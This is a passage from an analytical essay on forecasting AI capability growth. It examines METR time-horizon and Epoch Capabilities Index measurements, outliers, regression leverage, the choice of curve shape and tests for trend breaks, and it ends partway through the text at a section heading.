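The noise correction also brought METR's alternative curves closer together. Their estimates had differed by a factor of about 1.5, but after the correction, the four for which METR could calculate a result fell between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, but a forecaster who needed one number in March could reasonably have used about 8 hours instead of 12. An estimate of 8 hours is not very surprising, since the trend's value was 7.

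People look hardest at results that surprise them, so they find errors whose correction would bring those results back to the trend and miss errors in the results they expected. METR's original estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5 was close to the trend and attracted no such scrutiny, but METR later raised it by 55%. The best protection against this bias is to run the same checks on the last few unsurprising models as well.

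### Other measures of the same model

The last check is whether the result also appears on different tests. Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest case. In December 2025, METR first estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's, and many readers took this as a sign that progress had sped up.

A forecaster can compare scores on different scales by converting them to months. For each measure, the forecaster calculates the pace of improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then applies that pace from Opus 4 onward to find the date when an Opus model should have reached Opus 4.5's score.

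| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with schedule |
|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |
| Average success rate on METR's tasks | 2.4 months ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs | about a week behind |
| METR 80% time horizon | about a month behind |

The 50% horizon is the outlier. Three of the five rows come from the same attempts at the same tasks but disagree by more than five months, which suggests that the gap comes from the curve fit rather than the model. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* looked at the success rates for each range of task lengths and similarly concluded that the model was a month or two ahead of schedule and that much of the rest of its apparent lead was an artifact of the fit.

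METR's January revision raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon to 320 minutes, although the ECI figure implied about 200 minutes and a forecaster might have expected a downward revision. The estimate for GPT-5 rose much more, so Opus 4.5's lead over it shrank from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold, and Opus 4.5 ended up close to the revised trend. The other measures had correctly suggested that the gap between the two models was too large, but they could not show whether the estimate for Opus 4.5 was too high or the one for GPT-5 was too low.

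Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when the measures are similar. If a company trains a model heavily on coding, the model will probably beat the trend on both SWE-bench and METR's tasks, so the two results are only partly independent.

### Gary Marcus's objections

A few days after METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that readers were taking far too much from the chart. He wrote that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that the tasks are all software tasks. He also argued that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools around the model, such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models. He added that few exponential processes continue for long, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep growing at that rate.

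Most of these points are about what a time horizon means and don't show that the Mythos measurement was wrong. The source of the gains affects how long they can continue, but a tool that lets a model finish longer tasks still makes it more capable. The warning about exponentials applies to every growth trend and doesn't help predict when this one will end. Six months later, METR had longer tasks, and the leading model it tested was finishing work that takes a person about a week.

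Two of his points help in judging whether the result was an outlier. Mythos was not far off the trend on the ECI, which suggests that its general ability had not jumped as much as the METR chart implied. He also noted that METR was running out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% level. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, and METR still had harder tasks to give it. A forecaster can switch to the 80% series when the tasks become too easy to measure the 50% horizon. However, the 80% horizon is more sensitive to stray failures on easy tasks, and METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double it.

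A measurement can be too noisy to show how large an improvement is and still show that there was one. Lee concluded that Opus 4.6 was certainly better than earlier models but that nobody could say by how much. The intervals support this when the models compared are far enough apart in time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out just under a year before Opus 4.6. The top of Sonnet's interval is 106 minutes, and the bottom of Opus 4.6's is 5.3 hours. Even between those two extremes, the horizon tripled, which is a doubling about every seven months. The central estimates give a doubling about every three months. The data therefore show fast growth over the year, but they don't show whether growth was any faster in the last two months than in the rest.

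### Benchmarks and real work

A measurement can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to what AI does in a workplace. An early version of this objection, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, was that no model had scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's tasks. The newest version uses data from inside AI companies.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real research work. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did.

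His main evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the estimated rate at which agents completed research tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each pair of ranges turns those rates into horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
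|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2h 13m | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two ranges are the minimum for fitting a curve, and the 80% row depends on extending that curve to tasks much shorter than those in either range. But the October figure happens to match Naam's, and the table may explain why people read the same data so differently. Growth on real work at OpenAI is not much slower than METR's at 50% reliability, but there is hardly any at 80%. The curve has flattened, meaning that agents improved a lot on long tasks but still fail a fair share of short ones.

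Naam has a strong case about the level of capability. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of a little over two hours is about one-eighteenth of the work week in METR's November update. Some of that gap comes from using different people's times as the baseline. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little context, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. But that explains at most a tenfold gap, and his gaps at 80% are three or four times larger. Success rates also understate how much supervision the work needs. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

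His evidence on growth is weaker, because the tasks were not the same from month to month. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see 52% success, and moving to three quarters monitoring would raise that to 66% with no change in the model. If researchers instead hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the success rate will understate the improvement.

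METR's fixed tasks, by contrast, can show growth because every model is tested on the same tasks, but they can't show how capable models are at other kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

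OpenAI also tracks its models on an internal version of the ECI. The models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 a year for the field since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So OpenAI does not see a slowdown on benchmarks, despite its sobering workplace data.

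Forecasting real work from benchmarks depends on whether the gap between them is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach each milestone on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. If the gap is growing, the benchmark trend overstates the growth rate for real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Seven months of data from one company can't show whether the gap is constant, particularly when the answer changes with the success rate chosen.

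### Kinds of outlier

Statisticians classify outliers by how they relate to later observations. *Outliers in Time Series* (Fox, 1972) distinguished two types. An *additive outlier*, such as a scoring error, affects only one observation. An *innovational outlier* is a shock to the process itself that partly carries over into later values. *Outliers, Level Shifts, and Variance Changes in Time Series* (Tsay, 1988) extended the detection methods to further types, including the *level shift*, in which the series moves up or down and stays there.

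To see the difference, let $d_t$ be a model's distance from the trend in log horizon, and suppose that half of any unusual distance normally carries over to the next model, so that $d_t = 0.5\,d_{t-1} + a_t$, where $a_t$ is new random variation. A model then comes in at twice the trend value. Leaving aside other variation, the series would continue like this:

| Type | Surprising model | Next model | The one after |
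|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 2× trend | 1× | 1× |
| Innovational outlier | 2× trend | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Level shift | 2× trend | 2× | 2× |

For time horizons, a measurement error is an additive outlier and a one-off jump is a level shift. Faster growth is neither, but it can also first appear as a model whose time horizon is twice what the trend predicts.

Tsay's procedure fits a model to the series. For each odd point, it estimates the size of each type of effect that would best explain the point and compares that estimate with its standard error. It then removes the most significant effect and repeats the search until no effect passes the threshold. This works well in the middle of a series, where later observations can be compared with the table's right-hand columns.

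Chen and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Time Series with Outliers*, showed that statistical procedures may be unable to tell the types of outlier apart when the outlier is near the end of the data. If it is the last point, there are no later observations to help, and all three types predict the same value there, as the table's first column shows. They therefore have the same estimated size and test statistic, and no method can choose between them from the series alone. But they imply quite different forecasts. Chen and Liu therefore argued for combining the statistics with expert judgment, which here means evidence such as the RE-Bench scores.

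The noisier the measurements, the longer a forecaster has to wait to tell whether a surprising result is real. Suppose the trend is well known and the result reflects either a measurement error or a lasting doubling of the time horizon. If the typical error in a log horizon is 0.3, a forecaster who judges by the next model alone will choose wrongly about 12% of the time, and one who waits for two models will do so about 5% of the time. If the typical error is 0.6, about the size that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies, the forecaster will choose wrongly 28% of the time after one model and will need about eight models to reach 5%.

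The next record after Opus 4.6 was Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, when the old trend predicted around 10. This is weak evidence that Opus 4.6's high reading was not only a measurement error, because the Mythos reading also fell in the range where METR's test had stopped working. It may therefore be a measurement error too.

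## Measuring how far the last points move the forecast

A forecaster who can't wait for more models can still find out how much a doubtful result matters. If the forecast barely changes when the result is wrong by a factor of two, the forecaster doesn't need to settle whether it is right. For a straight-line trend, a short formula gives the size of the change.

### The weight of the last observation

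Ordinary regression draws the line through the average date $\bar t$ and the average value $\bar y$, with slope

$$b=\frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{S},\qquad S=\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2$$

The forecast for $h$ periods after the last observation is $\bar y + b\,(t_{\text{last}}+h-\bar t)$. Raising the last observation by one unit raises $\bar y$ by $1/n$ and the slope by $(t_{\text{last}}-\bar t)/S$, so the forecast rises by

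$$w=\frac1n+\frac{(t_{\text{last}}-\bar t)(t_{\text{last}}+h-\bar t)}{S}$$

With six quarterly time horizons, measured in doublings, the average date is 3.5 and $S$ is 17.5. For a forecast one year (four quarters) ahead, $w = 1/6 + 2.5\times 6.5/17.5 \approx 1.1$, so if the last horizon is one doubling too high, the forecast is 1.1 doublings too high. With twelve quarters of data, $w$ is only 0.45.

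For evenly spaced data the formula simplifies to $w=(4n-2+6h)/(n(n+1))$, which gives these weights:

| Quarterly points | Line at the last date | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

If the doubling time is 131 days and the last of six points is off by one doubling, the date when the trend reaches the one-year forecast shifts by nearly five months. With twelve points, it shifts by about two months.

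The other observations also have weights, and the oldest ones have negative weights. In the six-point example, the first point's weight is −0.76, so halving the oldest horizon raises the forecast by about three quarters of a doubling. This is why METR's downward revision of the GPT-4 scores made progress look faster.

When two points share an error, their weights add. The last two of six points have a combined weight of 1.8, so an error they share moves the forecast by 1.8 times its size. Errors at the upper end of METR's task suite are shared in this way, because the suite has too few hard tasks for either of the two newest models.

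### Why an influential point can look ordinary

The common check for bad data, a point's residual (its distance from the fitted line), works poorly at the end of a series because the last point pulls the line towards itself. The first column of the table above shows the size of this pull. With six points, a last observation one doubling above the true trend raises the line at its own date by 0.52 doublings, leaving a residual of only 0.48.

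That first-column weight is the exact measure of leverage. If $\ell$ is a point's leverage and $e$ its residual, its distance from a line fitted to all the other points is

$$\frac{e}{1-\ell}$$

and removing the point changes the forecast by $w\,e/(1-\ell)$. Leave-one-out refits do the same calculation by brute force. The forecaster removes each point in turn, fits the line again and records the new forecast.

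*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) provides a convenient dataset for trying this out. It re-estimates the horizons of 18 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, using isotonic regression instead of METR's logistic curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. The isotonic curves predicted held-out results about 8% better by the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. They gave a doubling time of 130 days, compared with 121 for logistic curves on the same data.

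Six of his models set successive records from April 2025 onwards: o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The last has a horizon of 6.2 hours. Here is what removing it does to a line through those six models and to a line through all 18:

| | Six latest record holders | All 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Its residual, in doublings | 0.74 | 0.69 |
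| Its distance from a line fitted without it | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Weight in a one-year forecast | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Forecast for 11 December 2026 | 16 hours | 27 hours |
| Forecast without GPT-5.2 | 7 hours | 24 hours |

GPT-5.2 has almost the same residual in both fits, but removing it cuts the six-model forecast by more than half and the 18-model forecast by about an eighth. In the six-model fit, its residual is only 1.3 times the typical scatter, which most people would ignore, but GPT-5.2 itself inflates that scatter. GPT-5.2 is three times the scatter of the other five models away from a line fitted to them, though a line through five points is itself uncertain.

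Cook's distance, named after the statistician R. Dennis Cook, combines leverage and residual in one number:

$$D=\frac{e^2}{2s^2}\times\frac{\ell}{(1-\ell)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the typical scatter around the line and the 2 is the number of fitted parameters. A common rule is to examine any point with a Cook's distance above $4/n$. GPT-5.2 has a distance of 0.75 in the six-model fit, just above the threshold of 0.67, and 0.05 in the 18-model fit, well below the threshold of 0.22. Cook's distance measures how much a point moves the line over the dates already observed, so the change in the forecast itself is a better guide for forecasters. None of these measures can show whether a point is wrong, because an accurate measurement of a real acceleration would have the same leverage as a mistake.

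Removing one point at a time can also miss a problem when two neighboring models are both too high, because the one that remains still pulls the line up. Removing the last two points together, and then the last three, fixes this.

### Where the line starts

The choice of first observation often changes the forecast more than the last observation does. METR's TH1.1 data gave three quite different doubling times, depending on where the line began. Extending each trend by one year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes gives:

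| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 93 hours |

All three lines describe the same recent models, and the forecasts differ almost fivefold after a single year.

Starting the fit later to exclude outdated history makes the forecast depend more on the newest measurement, which is the one most likely to change. Halving the number of quarterly points from twelve to six more than doubles the last point's weight in a one-year forecast. It also cuts $S$ from 143 to 17.5, which nearly triples the standard error of the slope.

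Doubling times estimated over short windows are unstable, as the estimates for 2024 show. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days (about six months) for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's original report, using nearly the same series, had suggested from only six models that the 2024 doubling time might be closer to three to five months.

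An estimate of how much growth has sped up depends on which recent points are included and which earlier period they are compared with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the newer pace was 1.9 times the older one, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure differs because it includes newer, unreleased models. A few extra points at the end therefore moved the estimate by 12%. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

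The best protection is to choose the rule for the start date before looking at the forecasts it produces. The rule needs a reason that doesn't depend on the trend. For example, the data could start on the first date with scores from the current version of the test. Starting where the line bends builds an acceleration into the forecast without testing for one.

### Why record holders run high

Record time horizons are biased upward, as record training compute estimates are, because a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement is too high. If the bias is constant, it raises the whole trend line without changing the slope. The slope changes if measurements get noisier or more models compete for each record. Suppose each record is the best of three equally capable models. With a model-specific error of 0.2 in the log horizon, the winner's measured horizon is typically 18% too high.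 With an error of 0.6, it is 66% too high. If the error grew steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over two years, the trend would gain about half a spurious doubling, and a true doubling time of 131 days would look like about 120. Only errors specific to one model have this effect.

A falsely high score also keeps later models out of a series that includes only record-setting models. If a model with a true horizon of six hours is measured at 12 hours, a model with a true horizon of eight hours released two months later won't appear in the series. The forecaster then sees a jump followed by a gap. Including every model would have shown that the jump was doubtful.

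The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR adds to this bias by measuring only models it expects to push the frontier. This is only partly true, because METR's update log also includes models well behind the leaders, such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

In Gulyas's data, fitting only the 12 models that set a record gives a slower trend, with a doubling time of 142 days compared with 130 for all 18 models. The two trend lines give almost the same value at the end of 2025, just under four hours. In March 2023 the record line is about 60% higher, mainly because it leaves out two weak early models, Claude 3 Opus and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. So the direction of the effect depends on which models the rule excludes. Including every model that ranked among the top few at its release favors lucky scores less than using only record-setters, and it provides more data points.

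### The shape of the curve

A straight line in the log horizon means that the doubling time never changes. Other shapes fit past data just as well. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 forum post, compared four shapes using a Bayesian model of METR's TH1.1 results. The model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that ability follows a chosen curve over time. The four curves were a straight line, a quadratic that speeds up, a flexible power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

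Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The dates at which they reach a given horizon differ a great deal:

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
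| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the nearer threshold 10 months apart and the further one 31 months apart. Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none of them covers the uncertainty about the curve's shape. According to the post, the intervals are also too narrow because it treats the human times as known exactly.

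In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early models badly. He guessed that the straight line and a power law that speeds up slightly would fit the whole period best. The post's author then refitted all four curves to the full series, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the longer series has a bend that none of the smooth curves follows well.

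One argument for expecting growth to speed up eventually is that an AI that could do anything a person can, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. METR considers this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shrink, and that the AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts are highly sensitive to that rate. The forum post also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data hardly changed the model's initial assumptions about that date.

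#### The case for a plateau

A simple example shows why METR doesn't trust the ceilings of logistic curves. Three equally spaced observations determine such a curve exactly. Suppose the first two horizons are 10 and 40 minutes:

| Third horizon | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| 140 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| 150 minutes | 22.7 hours |
| 160 minutes | None |

Raising the third horizon from 140 to 150 minutes more than doubles the ceiling, and at 160 minutes the growth is exactly exponential. METR's intervals are far wider than these differences.

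Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the opposite case in February, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning. In that model, base capabilities began to level off in November 2024 and reasoning would follow in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

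Their evidence for the single curve is that its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about 5 minutes instead of 18. But they measured errors in minutes, which gives the early models almost no influence. A five-minute error is negligible for a horizon of nearly three hours, but it is longer than GPT-4's entire horizon. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so it wasn't trying to minimize errors in minutes.

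Another of their results suggests that the comparison mostly reflects fitting methods. A version of their two-part model with exponential curves scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's line, even though that line is a special case of the model. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters and that they tested them only on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also call plausible.

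The single logistic curve was out of date before the paper appeared. Its inflection point is in mid-2025, when METR measured the leading models at roughly 100 minutes on its original suite. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December. By November 2026, the best model was finishing tasks that take a person a week.

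The argument behind the two-part model doesn't depend on those dates. When new techniques arrive one after another and multiply each other's effects, the total can keep growing roughly exponentially even as each technique levels off. That growth lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving, and a trend line fitted to the total cannot show whether they will.

#### The scale itself may bend

The shape also depends on how much harder tasks become when the horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from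 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The models most affected have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. Several of them are at the early end of any trend that starts in 2023, where the regression weights are negative, so errors in their horizons move the forecast in the opposite direction.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. This suggests that METR's line tracks general ability on the task suite quite well, even where the conversion into minutes is off. Extending the line is riskier, because nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length among tasks much longer than 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises over some range of lengths, horizons will jump across that range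 while ability grows at its usual pace, whereas a steep rise in difficulty will make them stall.

### A standard sensitivity table

All of these checks fit in one table, which takes a few minutes to make once the data are in a spreadsheet. The example here shows forecasts of the horizon one year after the last of Gulyas's 18 models, based on those models. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

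| Fit | Doubling time | Forecast for 11 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 models, straight line | 130 days | 27 hours |
| Without GPT-5.2 | 133 days | 24 hours |
| Also without Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 23 hours |
| Also without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 130 days | 27 hours |
| Starting in January 2024 | 117 days | 38 hours |
| Starting in September 2024 | 211 days | 10 hours |
| Record holders only | 142 days | 23 hours |
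| Quadratic in the log horizon | 116 days at the last model, then shorter | 40 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling of about 10 hours | Lengthens as it nears the ceiling | 8 hours |

Removing the last three models together hardly changes the forecast. Removing two of them lowers it by a sixth, but also removing the third, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, brings it back up because that model was below the trend line. A forecaster therefore didn't need to worry about GPT-5.2's score.

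The starting date matters much more, with forecasts ranging from 10 to 38 hours. The slow trend from September 2024 is suspicious. The 50% horizon depends on only one part of each model's success curve, but Gulyas also calculated a measure that uses the whole curve. That measure gives a doubling time of 124 days from September 2024, close to the figure for the full period. For o1-preview, the first model in the window, the 50% horizon is 46 minutes but the whole-curve measure is only 19 minutes. When one row of the table stands out, the first thing to check is the data at the start of its window.

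The choice of curve shape changes the forecast most, from 8 hours to 40, yet the shapes fit the data about equally well. The sum of squared residuals is 15.1 for the straight line and 14.9 for both the quadratic and the logistic curve. Lowering the logistic curve's ceiling to under seven hours raises the sum only to 15.1. In December 2025, these data alone could not have ruled out a plateau at that level, which the leading models passed within months.

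The range of forecasts in such a table isn't a probability interval. The rows aren't necessarily equally likely, and because each row changes only one thing, the table omits the effects of combined changes. For example, using only the six latest record holders and also dropping GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of seven hours, which is lower than any in the table.

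## Testing whether the pace has really changed

The choice of starting date and curve shape changed that forecast more than any single model did. Both choices depend on whether and when progress sped up. Econometricians have several tests for such trend breaks, which differ mainly in how much the forecaster has to know beforehand.

### When the date is known

The simplest test comes from Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960) and needs a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared residuals, which gives $S_1$. Fitting separate lines before and after the date gives a smaller sum, $S_2$. The test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

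$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, 2 is the number of extra coefficients in the two-line version, and 4 is its total.

The September 2026 table from Epoch AI contains 18 models that set an overall ECI record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An obvious date to test is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Fitting one line to all 18 records leaves a sum of squared residuals of 166.7, while fitting separate lines before and after that date leaves 19.3, so $F$ is 53. If there had been no break, $F$ would exceed 3.7 one time in twenty.

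A large $F$ means one line is not enough, but it doesn't show whether the level or the slope changed. In this example the early slope depends almost entirely on GPT-4, the only record from 2023. With GPT-4 included, records rose by 2.3 points a year before the break and 14.2 after it. Without it, the early rate is 11.5 points a year and $F$ falls to 7, which is still significant. Most of the remaining break is a jump of nearly five points in September 2024, with only a modest change in slope.

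### When the date comes from the data

Forecasters usually choose the date to test after noticing a bend in the trend. The Chow test's usual threshold is then too low, because the largest of many $F$ values tends to be bigger than one calculated at a date chosen before looking at the data.

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the correct threshold for when the forecaster searches for the break date. The forecaster calculates $F$ at every date except those near the ends of the sample, often the first and last 15%, and keeps the largest value. With two coefficients and plenty of data, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 to 5.9. A forecaster who searched for the date but still used 3.0 would find a break in roughly a third of the series that have none.

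Those thresholds assume a long series without a time trend, but AI capability series are short and trending. A forecaster can get a better threshold by simulating a thousand series, each made by adding random scatter of the observed size to the fitted straight line. The forecaster then searches each series for the best break date and records the largest $F$. The threshold is the value that the largest $F$ exceeds in only 5% of the simulated series.

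The same search can test whether the public record sped up again after 2024. Among the 13 record-setting reasoning models, the best-fitting additional break is between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro that October. The slope rises from 14.0 points a year before the break to 18.3 after it, but $F$ is only 3.8, which is below even the fixed-date threshold of 4.3 for this few models.

But a test with 13 models can miss a real change in pace. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two slopes runs from about 1.0 to 1.75, so the public records are consistent with both steady growth and a large acceleration.

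### Several breaks, or none

*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to any number of breaks. In the sequential version, the forecaster tests for one break, splits the data at any break found, and then tests each part for another. A computer can find the best set of break dates quickly, but the forecaster has to set a minimum number of observations per segment. Otherwise the best fit would be a separate line through every pair of neighboring points.

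This procedure finds the 2024 break in the ECI records and then stops, because the later candidate break fails the test. A second break would have split the records into segments of five, six and seven models.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to compare a straight line with a bent one. It rewards a close fit and charges for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{S}{n}+k\ln n$$

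$S$ is the sum of squared residuals, $k$ is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. A break date found by searching should count as a parameter. For the 13 reasoning records, one line scores 6.7 and two separate lines score 6.5, which is too close to favor either. Leaving the break date out of $k$ would lower the second score to 3.9 and make the break look fairly convincing.

BIC can also compare shapes that are not special cases of each other, such as a bent line and a smooth curve. But it only ranks the candidates, so the top-ranked one may still describe the data poorly.

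### The evidence for a break in 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change in the ECI's growth rate using data up to December 2025. It relaxed its usual rules to include models back to December 2021, which gave 17 record-setting models. It then fitted a line whose slope changes once, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

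| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for the straight one. When Epoch AI resampled the record holders 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The original BIC scores correspond to an $F$ of about 10, while the threshold would be roughly 9 by Andrews's calculation when the break date is chosen by searching the data. So the evidence for a break was good but not overwhelming. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024.

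Reasoning models could still have caused the ECI break, even though the interval for its date ends about three weeks before OpenAI released its first ones. Epoch AI required the two segments of its fit to meet at the break, and a line without a gap has to bend early if the real change includes a jump. Epoch AI's later analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 points and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a sudden jump in September could easily appear as a gradual bend in the spring.

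#### Eight curves and four measures

The first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes. Three use straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend chosen by BIC, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five are smooth curves that can steepen, including one that becomes infinite on a definite date.

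Epoch AI judged the shapes by how well they predicted models they had not been fitted to. It fitted each shape to the earliest models, measured the errors for the following six months, added one more model and repeated the process. It applied this to four measures of capability:

| Measure | Faster since 2024? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Yes |
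| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the first three measures. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as steep as that of the non-reasoning models. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well on each measure, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular form of it.

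The earlier estimate of a 40% acceleration used data from TH1, the old version of METR's test. In this study, Epoch AI used TH1.1 and still found that time horizons had accelerated, so the finding doesn't depend on the old version. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with the data arranged in four ways, including one designed to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and the main conclusions held.

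WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration.

#### Two straight lines

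By September 2026, Epoch AI had added a few more months of models, and the trend for reasoning models was still a straight line, rising 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If the pace jumped once to a steeper straight line, forecasts would show steady gains from then on, rather than the ever larger gains of an accelerating curve.

The non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. The two groups overlap during the last few months of that line, and the best non-reasoning models stay close to it. Such evidence is hard to get from a break date, because the models released before it may all differ from those released after it. The comparison still isn't a controlled experiment, because developers chose which models to train to reason and probably put their best new methods into those models.

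### Could both measures share a fault?

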